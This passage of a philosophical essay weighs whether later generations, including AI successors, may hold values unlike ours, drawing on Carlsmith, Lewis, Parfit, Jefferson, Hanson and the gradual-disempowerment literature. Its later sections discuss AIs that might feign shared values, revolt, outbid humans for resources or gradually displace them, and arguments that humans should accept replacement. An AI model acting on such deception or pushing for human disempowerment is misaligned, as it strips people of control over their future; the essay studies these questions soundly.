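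People can also care about something at several levels of generality at once. Suppose a man's concern for music adds up to 100 points, with 10 for the hip hop songs he knows, 20 for hip hop in general, 40 for music of any kind and 30 for any skilled form of expression. A future that has music but no hip hop keeps 70 points. One that has no music but some art we can't imagine keeps 30. He can recognise each future to some degree.

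The man could not easily find out his real numbers, for the reason Hanson gives. He hardly needs them to withhold approval, because he can regret the loss of music without knowing how much he regrets it. But they matter a good deal if he wants to stop other people from doing something, because those people can fairly ask what he is protecting and how much of it would survive anyway.

### Carlsmith's "An Even Deeper Atheism"

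Yudkowsky would think the man with 30 points left is too optimistic, because he believes that values are fragile and that a future which gets them slightly wrong could lose nearly everything. He gives examples of futures that lack just one thing. People without boredom might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience, and people with no concern for reality might live inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what this belief implies about the people around us.

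The best formal argument he has found for fragility is called *extremal Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people rely on it for control. The argument is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices and still disagree completely about the best possible outcome.

Suppose that Ann cares about both pleasure and variety, and scores a future by multiplying them. Ben cares only about pleasure. At first they put 2 units of effort into pleasure and 5 into variety, so Ann's score is 2 × 5 = 10. If they gain another unit and spend it on pleasure, Ann's score rises to 3 × 5 = 15 and Ben is happier too, so they look like allies. When they have 10 units and can divide them freely, an even split would give Ann 5 × 5 = 25, but Ben would put everything into pleasure, which would give her 10 × 0 = 0.

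Ben's favourite future is a disaster for Ann only because she multiplies pleasure by variety. If she added them instead, it would be worth 10 to her, the same as the even split. Carlsmith says that the argument for fragility is not airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why similar values lead to very different futures.

If values are this fragile, people alive today are a danger as well as our distant descendants. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy almost all value if they had complete power and still thought this way after reflection. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first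 group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Many other people want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so they disagree about who should benefit.

Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion could slightly change what you care about. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, even your future self might be a threat, and you can trust only yourself as you are now. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it involves no faith in anyone else's heart. He does not attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions push towards it unless something softens them. Carlsmith himself thinks a great many people would create a future far better than a worthless one.

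Someone who refuses a future because small differences in values would make it worthless must therefore either drop that claim or add to her argument. If she dropped it, she could trust her neighbours and many of her descendants, but to refuse a particular future she would have to show that it is bad, not just that its values have changed.

She could keep the claim and add that humans would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about convergence count against it too. Adding it would also weaken her case against human descendants, since they would presumably also agree after enough reflection.

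She could also base her refusal on relationships instead of similar values. Scheffler's researcher needs people to come after her, and Williams's resister is loyal to human beings, but neither has to share all of those people's aims. Someone who refuses on these grounds may have to stand by descendants whose values she dislikes, as parents often do.

Or she could stop assuming that one person or group will decide everything. Carlsmith observes that people have always lived together without identical values. They rely partly on checks and balances, so they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. A commenter on the essay added that if powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. Each person has a smaller share of power among 8 billion people than among 800 million, but he doubted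 that even a selfish person would be better off in the smaller population. He allowed that powerful newcomers could be dangerous if they were warlike or formed an alliance against everyone else.

If every powerful group cared only about making staples or drawing pins, a balance of power between them would protect nothing that we value. People who care about music, friendship or justice would need enough power of their own to defend them. But someone who wants only a secure place for these things can let people she doesn't understand decide the rest. She is asking for much less than someone who wants the whole future to match her values.

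## Does steering the values of later generations wrong them?

Someone who wants later generations to keep making music has to influence what they care about, and people who haven't been born can't consent to that. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar, thought such influence could become tyranny.

### Lewis's Conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis argues that what people call man's power over nature is power that some people have over others. An aeroplane gives its owner power over passengers who need to travel and over people he can bomb. Contraception gives the living power over future people, because the living decide who will exist. Every generation has some power over the next, and reduces the previous generation's power when it rejects their traditions. Lewis then imagines an age that learns, through eugenics and a perfected psychology, to make its descendants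 exactly as it pleases. Those descendants would have better machines but less power, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use the machines. In practice, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would rule billions of people.

Teachers have always tried to shape the young, but in the past they had little power to do so, and Lewis was grateful for that. Locke, for example, thought children should wear leaky shoes, but mothers and nurses mostly ignored such plans. Earlier teachers also believed in a moral law that bound them as much as their pupils. Lewis called this law the Tao and thought civilisations everywhere had recognised it. If a Roman father believed that it was sweet to die for his country, he was passing on what he took to be a truth when he told his son so. Lewis compared him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who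 only thought the belief would be useful was more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

The Conditioners no longer believe in the Tao. They can't appeal to duty or the survival of the species, because they are deciding whether people will feel any duty or care whether the species survives. Lewis concludes that they have only their impulses to act on, and that because these come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather, nature rules the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else.

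### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith's reply depends on whether there is such a moral law. If there is, he thinks Lewis is right to worry that people who deny it will lose sight of it. Even if they did what it required, they would be imposing their own will instead of answering to a standard that also bound the people they shaped. But a moral law would not make every way of teaching it acceptable, just as Christians can believe their faith is true and still condemn inquisitions.

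If there is no moral law, Lewis has almost nothing to say about what people should do. He claims that all rule is tyranny without a belief in objective value. That would be troubling if true, but it wouldn't show that objective value exists. His charge also applies to far more people than the Conditioners. If a father is a tyrant whenever his lesson rests only on his own will, then without a moral law every parent, teacher and novelist is a tyrant, though less powerful than the Conditioners.

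Carlsmith also denies that the Conditioners would have only impulses to guide them. If they could make everyone love cruelty, they could refuse because they care about the people it would hurt. Lewis would object that this concern is itself in question, so they can't rely on it to decide. Carlsmith answers that they are using their present concern to choose between two possible futures, and that being able to change it doesn't remove it. Similarly, a man with a pill that would stop him loving his daughter still loves her while he decides whether to take it.

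This shows that the Conditioners could have reasons, but not that the people they shape would have to accept them. Carlsmith admits that this is a serious difficulty for anti-realists. A realist can say that good moral teaching leads pupils towards the truth and propaganda doesn't, but an anti-realist has to distinguish them in some other way. She might decide only to help people see what follows from the values they already have. That could work with adults, but Carlsmith describes a young child as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. Before parents teach their daughter to share, there may be no answer yet to whether she is generous or selfish at heart.

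Carlsmith therefore relies on norms that many people already accept about how an influence works and whether people consent to it, understand it and can walk away. For example, he is happy for someone to try to convert him with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. These norms are sensible, but nobody can ask for the consent of people who don't exist yet.

### The boulder

In Carlsmith's main example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it towards another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very glad to exist. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith used the same case, with different names, against Hanson's suggestion that controlling future people's values means brainwashing or lobotomising them. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Alice, who never exists, or change Bob's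 values, since he had none before. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain while she slept would be quite different, because she would already have values and the change would go against them.

Lewis would still call Bob weaker, because you settled in advance what he would do. Carlsmith imagines giving Bob a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. You created Bob knowing that he would choose joy, but he can still think for as long as he likes before he chooses. Someone with exactly the same brain who had been produced by accident would make the same choice and be no freer. Carlsmith relies on *compatibilism*, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. Someone who rejects compatibilism may conclude that neither Bob nor his accidental double is free, but in that case you took no freedom away by creating Bob.

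The argument assumes that both Bobs have the same abilities. A planner could instead create a Bob who panics whenever anyone questions the value of joy. One reader of Carlsmith suggested that Bob is probably freer if he can understand why he has his values and reject them. That seems right, and it gives us a better test than Lewis's. We should ask whether later people will be able to question their values, and not only whether someone planned them.

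### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why most of our effects on distant generations are like diverting the boulder. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A policy that changes daily life across a country changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it will have affected almost everyone's ancestry. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

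Suppose a government redesigns its schools today to make people obedient. In 2200 a woman complains that this policy made her servile. But without the policy she would never have been born, and other people would have lived instead. If her life is worth living, the policy has not made her worse off. The *non-identity problem* is that a choice like this can seem to wrong future people even though it makes none of them worse off.

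Parfit still thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. People may also have complaints that don't depend on being worse off. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree to have a child for a rich man who wants a slave. The child would not otherwise exist, and his life may still be worth living, but it would be absurd to tell him that nobody had wronged him.

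A complaint about *domination* can still hold in the same way. Many political philosophers say people are dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if he never does. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. Nobody has changed the copies' values, and they like their lives, but Carlsmith thinks this may still be tyranny. If the regime would use force against any copy who changed his mind, the copies are dominated. The complaint is weaker if the dictator is dead and nobody enforces his wishes.

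People can also complain that someone changed their values after they were born. The school policy may explain why the woman was born, but her teachers taught a girl who already existed. She can say that they should have taught *her* to think for herself. The boulder case therefore excuses less than it seems to, because schools, sermons and advertisements all influence people who already exist.

Changing an existing person's values by force may sometimes be right. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children and can be stopped only with a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may shoot the dart, since it would be permissible to kill the man to save the children. But he would judge the case very differently if the target were a law-abiding woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her backyard, because strange values alone do not justify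 the dart.

### Hanson on fairness

Grace asked Hanson whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what we care about. In Lantz's paraphrase, he replied that this didn't seem feasible or fair, and asked why we shouldn't let them choose what they become, as we do. He compared this to raising children to be like us while letting them choose some things for themselves. In his 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", he accepted that we teach children values, but noted that we are often revolted by brainwashing that leaves them unable to question what they have learned. So he objects to extreme control but can accept a good deal of influence.

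Hanson also imagined people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. Grace pointed out that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Hanson replied that they didn't try to constrain all later computers. The example fits his view that people learn by trying things, but it is little help in judging fairness, because designing a computer badly doesn't wrong the computer.

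The comparison with children is better, but it fits badly with Hanson's view that argument does little to change values. If he is right, descendants whom we leave alone won't choose what they become any more than foragers chose farming. Competition, chance and anyone else trying to influence them will decide much of it. Carlsmith asks why those other people should have a better claim to influence the future than we do. He also sees no reason in principle to prefer mindless natural forces, since they have produced parasitic wasps and smallpox as well as us.

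Parents also have less power than the comparison suggests. A girl who grows up in a strict family may have an irreverent uncle, read library books and leave home at eighteen. If one generation could set everyone's values at once, nobody would be left to show her different ones. This difference supports Hanson's argument, because it makes strong control of the future harder to justify than strict parenting.

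Another difference counts against his view. A reader of the 2012 comment objected that people often had different values from their ancestors, but did not typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate them. Parents can let a son choose his own career partly because few careers would endanger the family. If they had good reason to think he would grow up to kill people, they would have less reason to let him shape his own character.

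Fairness therefore gives us a reason to leave later people able to change the values we give them. It doesn't require us to give them none, which would be impossible anyway, because a child has to pick up some values before she can choose others.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

The future American presidents Thomas Jefferson and James Madison disagreed about how far one generation may bind another. In a letter to Madison of 6 September 1789, Jefferson starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and keep what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argued that if a man could leave his debts attached to his land for ever, he could spend in his lifetime what it would produce for generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. He thought a whole generation had no more right to do this than one man. In *The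 Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993), the historian Herbert Sloan notes that the principle was already a cliché, though an important one.

To turn his principle into a time limit, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all reach 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could take on a debt for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at age 54. Real generations overlap, so he then used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with that many births a year, and deaths at those ages, would always have 348,417 members over 21. Jefferson calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

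The number of adults in this model stays constant, so someone new comes of age for every adult who dies. After about 19 years, most adults are therefore people who had no say in the original decision. Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law expires at that point, and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force and not of right. No nation could validly take on a debt for longer either. (With today's longer lives, the same method would give roughly thirty years.)

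Jefferson asked Madison to imagine that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa and spent it on food and drink. They would pay no interest for 19 years, and then France would pay 12⅝ per cent of the loan every year for ever. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe nothing. He doesn't explain the 12⅝ per cent figure, but it fits an interest rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, the debt would grow to about 2.53 times the loan in 19 years, and 5 per cent of that is about 12.6 per cent of the original sum.

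Jefferson expected the objection that later people can simply repeal a law they dislike. He answered that an unpopular law can last a long time because representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies and bribery corrupts them. If laws expired, the people who wanted to keep one would have to win the vote.

Jefferson's practice fell far short of his principle. He wrote that the living are masters of their own persons while he held other people in slavery. He died in 1826 with huge debts, and his heirs sold about 130 enslaved people to help pay what he owed.

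In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one but doubted it would work. He thought a constitution that expired so often would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk leaving the country without a government. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over who should have it next.

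Madison also questioned the theory, arguing that the living inherit the dead's improvements to the land as well as the land itself, so they may owe something in return. A generation might also borrow to fight off an invasion that would have harmed its great-grandchildren. Madison thought the United States had perhaps taken on its debt mainly for posterity. He held that the debt left to later people should never exceed the benefits earlier people had secured for them, though he suspected that few national debts would pass even that test.

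Madison preferred *tacit assent*, by which people who don't object to an established law count as accepting it. Without it, he argued, even majority rule would not bind anyone who came of age after its adoption. But he would have welcomed Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

Madison's argument is stronger on debts and property, but tacit assent is much less convincing when one generation has shaped the next one's values. If people could have objected to a law, their silence is evidence that they accept it. But if someone has given them the values that make them approve, their approval has the same weakness as the gladness test. Jefferson's solution doesn't work for values either. A legislature can let a tax expire after 19 years, but it can't make a belief expire, and the people voting on whether to renew it would have grown up with it. Jefferson himself tried to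 shape young people's political beliefs. In 1825, with Madison's help, he prescribed political texts for the law school of the University of Virginia, partly to keep out doctrines he opposed.

### How much choice different methods leave

| Method | What later people can still do | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Reject what they learned, if they meet other views | A change of mind |
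| Endowments | Refuse the money, or raise their own for something else | Usually a court or a legislature |
| Constitutions with amendment rules | Hold any values and campaign for change | A large and well-organised majority |
| Genetic selection | Resist or redirect inclinations that someone else chose | Different choices by later parents |
| Value lock-in | Pursue the fixed values in different ways | Nothing, if it works as intended |

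Teaching leaves children more choice when they can also learn from other sources. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which adults violate if they close off important options before the child is old enough to choose. One of his examples was a 1972 United States Supreme Court decision that let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A fourteen-year-old who leaves school can still become a farmer but will find it much harder to become a doctor.

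Endowments can last much longer than teachers. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school for poor white orphan boys. It did not admit black boys until 1968, after a long legal fight. Girard could not make anyone in 1968 share his views, but the terms of his gift kept black boys out of the school more than a century after his death.

A constitution can allow amendments and still make them very difficult. Amending the American one requires the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 can block a change, and the 13 least populous have less than 5 per cent of the population. Jefferson's point about repeal applies here, because later people have the right to change the rule but a small minority can prevent them from using it.

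Genetic selection raises the non-identity problem because parents who choose one embryo over another are choosing who will exist, as in the boulder case. Editing an embryo may instead alter someone who would have existed anyway. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that a child can't argue with a genetic design and later reject it, as she can with her parents' teaching. The difference is real, but he may have exaggerated it. A woman whose parents selected her for religious feeling could still become an atheist, and many people can't give up what their parents taught them.

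Value lock-in would take away more choice than any of these, and democratic approval would do little to justify it. Suppose the world's population stays at eight billion, people live for eighty years and humanity lasts another 800,000 years. There would then be 10,000 successive populations of eight billion. If everyone alive today voted to fix the same values, the voters would be only about 0.01 per cent of the people who had to live by those values. Carlsmith makes the same point about any process that happens within one generation, however inclusive.

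### Is protecting revision also a form of lock-in?

Carlsmith thinks we can try to prevent a worthless future without making our present values permanent, as long as we leave room for moral progress we would endorse on reflection. In practice, that means protecting people's ability to revise their values, which would require free argument, accurate records, the right to dissent and leave, and some way to change the rules. Later generations could then correct any moral mistakes we have missed.

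But if later people can never abolish the process, someone has locked in the values behind it. The reader who wanted Bob to be able to reject his values also proposed that each generation should be free to revoke past decisions, but not to stop the next generation from doing the same. John Stuart Mill used similar reasoning in *On Liberty* against letting people sell themselves into slavery, because a man who does so uses his freedom once and gives up all later use of it. A generation that ended revision would do worse, because it would give up other people's freedom along with its own.

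This is a good reason to treat revision differently from other values, but it doesn't make the process neutral. A religious community that values unquestioning obedience will lose something if its children must hear other views and be free to leave. Its members could fairly say that outsiders had imposed values on them. The rules of the process also affect the results. A council of philosophers might keep different values than a popular vote would, and someone has to decide which gets the final say.

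Protecting people's ability to revise their values also requires fixing some particular values. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy, though it lapses if the German people freely adopt a new one. A ban on slavery could have a similar status, because slaves can't take part in revising their society's values. The same argument would not justify making everyone love string quartets forever, since people who dislike them can still take part.

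Jefferson's rule faces this problem too. If it expired after 19 years like any other law, the next generation could adopt a permanent constitution. If it never expired, the dead would be binding the living. Jefferson could answer that no generation made the rule, because it was part of the law of nature. That is close to Lewis's answer, and only people who believe in such a law can give it. An anti-realist has to admit that she protects later generations' ability to revise their values because she values it herself, and that some of them might have preferred more settled values. She can still argue that this leaves them more able to disagree with her than locking in the rest of her values would.

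## Are artificial successors a further case of the same change?

Arguments about how far one generation may shape the next usually assume the next will be human. Some writers think intelligent machines would also be our descendants, in the sense that matters. If so, the argument from precedent also covers artificial intelligence (AI), and someone who accepts that human descendants will have strange values should accept the same of machines.

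### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view its best-known early form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that our distant ancestors passed on almost nothing but genes, while we also pass on a growing body of culture, stored in our heads, libraries and computers. This culture still needs living people to maintain it, but machines do more of the work each year. Moravec expected machines eventually to repair, copy and improve themselves without help. Our DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

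He was cheerful about this. He wrote that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change", but he denied that this meant oblivion, and he regretted that so much of what people learn now dies with them. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine, excerpted by Elon University, he said that humans evolved to live in tribal villages of up to 200 people. He compared us in cities to animals that have had to learn circus tricks, but said we could build robot children to suit the new conditions.

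Moravec also thought that a world run by such machines would differ from ours as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry before it. If he was right, the change from foraging to farming is a poor guide to this one. The origin of life is also a poor guide, because nobody existed beforehand to approve of it or object to it.

### Hanson on AIs as descendants

Hanson takes up Moravec's phrase in his Quillette essay and calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you shape how you and your descendants behave, and he says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now building AIs that express things like laughter, friendship, markets and democracy, and those AIs will build others with the same features, so they will pass on your genes.

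The part about culture has some scientific support. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?* reports that Timothy Waring, an economist at the University of Maine, and his colleague Zachary Wood argue that culture has become the leading force in human evolution because practices spread faster than genes. But how fast culture spreads doesn't determine who counts as a descendant. Suppose raiders killed everyone in a village and kept its songs and recipes. By Hanson's definition, the raiders would be partly the villagers' descendants, but that would not have comforted the villagers.

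*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a critical blog post, accuses Hanson of failing to make a basic distinction. He does seem to conflate genetic and cultural inheritance. He calls it a "huge evolutionary mistake" to follow an instinct to fight AIs. But if people's protective instincts evolved because they spread DNA, resisting an AI need not be a mistake by that standard, since an AI that has learned people's jokes still carries none of their DNA.

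Hanson supports the comparison by predicting that AIs will inherit much of our culture. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he expects firms to build early AIs for jobs designed around people and to make them comfortable to deal with, so the AIs will share many of our values and habits. He also predicts that their values will drift along with ours while AIs are a minority of the economy, and will keep drifting with less influence from us once AIs dominate it.

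His second prediction is that future humans will differ from us more than people expect, even without AI. He sees no fixed human core that would limit the change, and he thinks genetic engineering and mind-reading technology will allow new kinds of change. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Aaronson that people who fear AI must believe that AIs would evolve beyond anything reasonable but our human descendants would not.

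### Is fear of AI a prejudice?

Hanson explains the asymmetry psychologically. After more than a dozen recorded conversations about AI risk, he concluded that people disagree mainly because some "other" AIs more, meaning they see humans as "us" and AIs as "them". Those who felt more partial to humans also tended to think AIs would be more selfish, more deceptive and better able to unite in a revolt. He compares this to how people who favour their own race or sex tend to see everyone else. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse.

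Hanson's evidence is that these opinions tend to go together, but they would also do so if people inferred one from another. Someone who concludes that training is an unreliable way to instil values has grounds to expect AIs to be both selfish and deceptive, whatever she feels about machines. Hanson's own opinions also go together, and he concedes that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it.

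Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people, you may keep your children away from him. Yudkowsky and others who fear AI generally don't object to its being made of silicon, and would care about its welfare if it could be happy. Carlsmith adds that appeals for tolerance usually point to something people share, such as being able to suffer. Anyone who thinks it is all right to own a laptop but wrong to own a slave treats some difference between the two as morally important.

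A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suggested that the real dispute is about which side of that line AIs fall on. Hanson assumes they will have values, while his opponents picture something more like automated factories that keep building cars after all the people have gone.

In Lantz's paraphrase, Aaronson distinguished between wanting your group to dominate and merely wanting it to continue to exist, and he expected far more people to accept the second kind of partiality. Wanting your group to continue to exist is enough reason to object to an AI that would kill everyone.

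Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not argued enough for his first prediction. An AI that firms have trained to fit into the human economy might still have values unlike ours, just as a spy can do an office job for years without sharing his employer's aims. Grace had a similar doubt. When Hanson told her that ChatGPT cares whether *Star Trek* is better than *Star Wars*, she answered that it can briefly pretend to care.

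Carlsmith finds the second prediction more interesting, though he suspects Hanson exaggerates it, and he draws the opposite conclusion from it. If human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, people who care about the future would have a reason to influence the values of later humans as well as those of AIs. Hanson wants people to treat their human and AI descendants alike by fearing AIs less, but they could also do so by worrying more about their human descendants.

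### How much would it resemble past changes?

Human children inherit a body as well as a culture. Their hunger, pain and much of their attachment to their parents depend on genes that change slowly, which is the protection for human nature that Grace described. An AI inherits only the culture. Aaronson pointed out that today's systems learn from our collective output and so in some sense understand our values, but a good con man also understands what his victims care about.

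AI training also differs from bringing up children. Hanson complains that worried people want AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us", which few would accept for a child. Carlsmith uses his boulder case to show that choosing which mind to create doesn't brainwash anyone, but he concedes that present AI training is not much like creating a mind from scratch and that it raises more serious worries about brainwashing. If AIs matter morally, their likeness to children may give us duties towards them as well as reasons to tolerate their differences. Mowshowitz says he holds AIs to a stricter standard than his grandchildren, but that he would also be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him in the way he expects AIs to.

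Aaronson thinks the most important difference is speed. In Lantz's paraphrase, he said that people can accept each generation changing by 1 per cent, even if this eventually leads somewhere very different. An abrupt takeover worries them much more, partly because they would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

The length of a generation affects how quickly values change. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of what the last one valued, about half of the original values remain after 69 generations. With human generations of 30 years, that takes about 2,070 years. If a new generation of AIs appeared every year, the same change would take 69 years, which is within a human lifetime.

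Hanson replied that AI will change continuously too, with each version close to the one before. Aaronson has little in common with the two-year-old he once was, but identifies with him through all the selves in between. That continuity mainly reassures those who are part of the chain. Hanson also told Mowshowitz that change won't happen faster than we can adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. If those are AIs, humans may not be adapting at all.

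Cultures often change only as older people die. AIs could take over while everyone is still alive, and would displace children along with their grandparents. Hanson answers that humans who lived long enough would also see younger people overtake them. Retired people live well in countries run by the young, but they rely on pensions, property rights and often the support of their children.

A meeting between two peoples may be a closer precedent for artificial successors than a change of generations. Aaronson mentioned the earlier human species that ours interbred with a little and mostly wiped out. The spread of farming, a main example in the argument from precedent, was also partly a meeting of this kind, because many foragers lost their land to farmers who were not their children. When the farmers' descendants say today that the result was acceptable, the foragers who left no descendants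 have no one to reply on their behalf.

The change might also come by force. Hanson allows for this but says human descendants might also mislead their elders about their intentions and then revolt. He trusts law and competition more than shared values to keep the peace. He told Aaronson that someone moving abroad asks whether the country has stable laws and respects property. Aaronson answered that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have wanted to look at the culture as well, because laws and culture change together.

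Hanson's other example was the large corporation, which he thinks behaves tolerably because law and customers force it to. Aaronson replied that corporations contain people whom others can blame. Hanson thought the law could hold an AI in the same position accountable. Carlsmith's objection is harder to answer. A court can fine a corporation because the state has more force than the corporation does, and he doubts that the laws and customs protecting people would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power.

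Finally, every earlier change in human values left people who could enjoy their lives. Grace told Hanson that a process that had no experience and only worked to increase a number would be bad, even if it behaved just like someone enjoying herself. Hanson suggested that firms could cheaply add experience to every AI, and guessed that customers would pay at least 5 per cent more for a cook or chauffeur that had it. Grace thought they might prefer workers without it. Customers can only see behaviour, so they would be paying for signs of experience. Hanson thinks the easiest way to produce those signs may be to produce experience itself, and Moravec expected machines to develop consciousness comparable to ours. If both are wrong, the successors could not be glad, and so would fail even the gladness test.

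### The safeguard in earlier changes

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and three others suggest a reason why changes that nobody chose might have turned out acceptably, but they expect this reason to stop applying. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Duvenaud said that states treated people well while they needed them, and the argument also covers economies and cultures. People deliberately steer all three, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the authors think that being needed matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen what happens without it. For over a century, about 60 per cent of output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. People can buy things such as coffee mostly because other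 people will pay for their work.

Suppose that schooling a child costs a state 100 and adds 150 to the taxes she will pay. A ruler who cares only about revenue will fund her schooling. If machines do the work and her schooling adds only 20, he will fund it only if he cares about her or has to answer to her parents.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold and practise them, so the most harmful ones tended to die out with their communities, as Hanson also says. A community whose creed forbade sowing crops would starve. Plenty of harmful customs lasted anyway, but the harm they could do was limited. If machines grew the food and also wrote and spread most of what people read, a creed could keep spreading after it had ruined everyone who believed it.

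The paper gives a small early example of a cultural pattern that machines copy easily. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the paper also predicts that AI will speed up cultural change in general, which would leave people less time to learn how to resist the worst new patterns.

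They distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. Their comparison is with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and stay in touch with one another, but remain marginal in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs have outbid them for land and energy.

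The safeguard never gave people much protection. Slave owners kept slaves because they needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that past societies produced abhorrent results, and they don't claim that present institutions are just. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, objects that their framework depends on institutions now serving people well enough that mistakes get corrected. If they have misjudged this, it argues, much of the rest of their argument needs another look. The essay also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate to AIs because humans are inefficient, lose their own abilities as a result, and then find it harder to resist delegating more.

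Hanson's theory of cultural drift implies that much of the safeguard is already gone, since he thinks cultures now hardly ever die out because of their mistakes. Automation might then remove only what is left. Either way, the fact that people survived earlier changes is weaker evidence that they will survive the next one, because earlier societies needed people.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the point about culture but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power if its AIs were *aligned*, meaning they reliably did what people wanted. Wages would disappear, but humans would still own land, shares and machines. All income would go to humans if AIs owned nothing, and governments could tax anything AIs did earn. People with money would still decide which books and films made a profit. They could also see whom AI-made entertainment had harmed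 and copy people who were flourishing instead.

This objection depends heavily on whether AIs can own things. Suppose that firms under AI control start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while human owners get the same return but spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year. The firms would own half of the world's wealth after about 230 years. Humans might still be much richer than they are now, so their disempowerment would be relative. It would not happen this way if the law never let AIs own property or control firms for their own purposes.

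Few people own much capital, however, and the post's author expects power to become concentrated among them, along with business executives and officials. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Extreme concentration of power would not make the change acceptable, because a few dozen people who controlled the AIs would be much like Lewis's Conditioners, and everyone else would still have lost their say.

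Economists often object that some work will always be worth paying humans to do. Duvenaud agreed in principle when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, but thought employing people might be more trouble than it was worth. Few firms would want to hire a twelve-year-old even for a dollar an hour, and people may come to think it irresponsible to let a human perform surgery.

He called good advice from aligned AIs the biggest reason for hope, since they could warn people about what was happening. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also deny citizens AIs that could help them organise a really effective protest. He said it was not at all clear whether better advice or stronger competition would have more influence in the long run.

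*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. It argues that because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they should find it fairly easy to coordinate, and that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond. One reason for doubt, which Kulveit and colleagues had already given, is that companies can use the money they make from replacing people to influence governments and public opinion.

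The hopeful author then makes the strongest case for the other side. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival parts of the world. People who hand more control to somewhat misaligned AIs get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that an AI's aims are as good as anyone's, or that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter to them. They prefer AIs that don't contradict them. People who disapprove start fewer AI companies and own a smaller share of the world each year, without anyone having to seize power.

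In that story, the belief that humans should accept their replacement spreads because it helps people profit from the change. The argument from precedent could become popular in the same way. Its popularity would then be no evidence that it is right, although it still could be.

### Drift among later AIs

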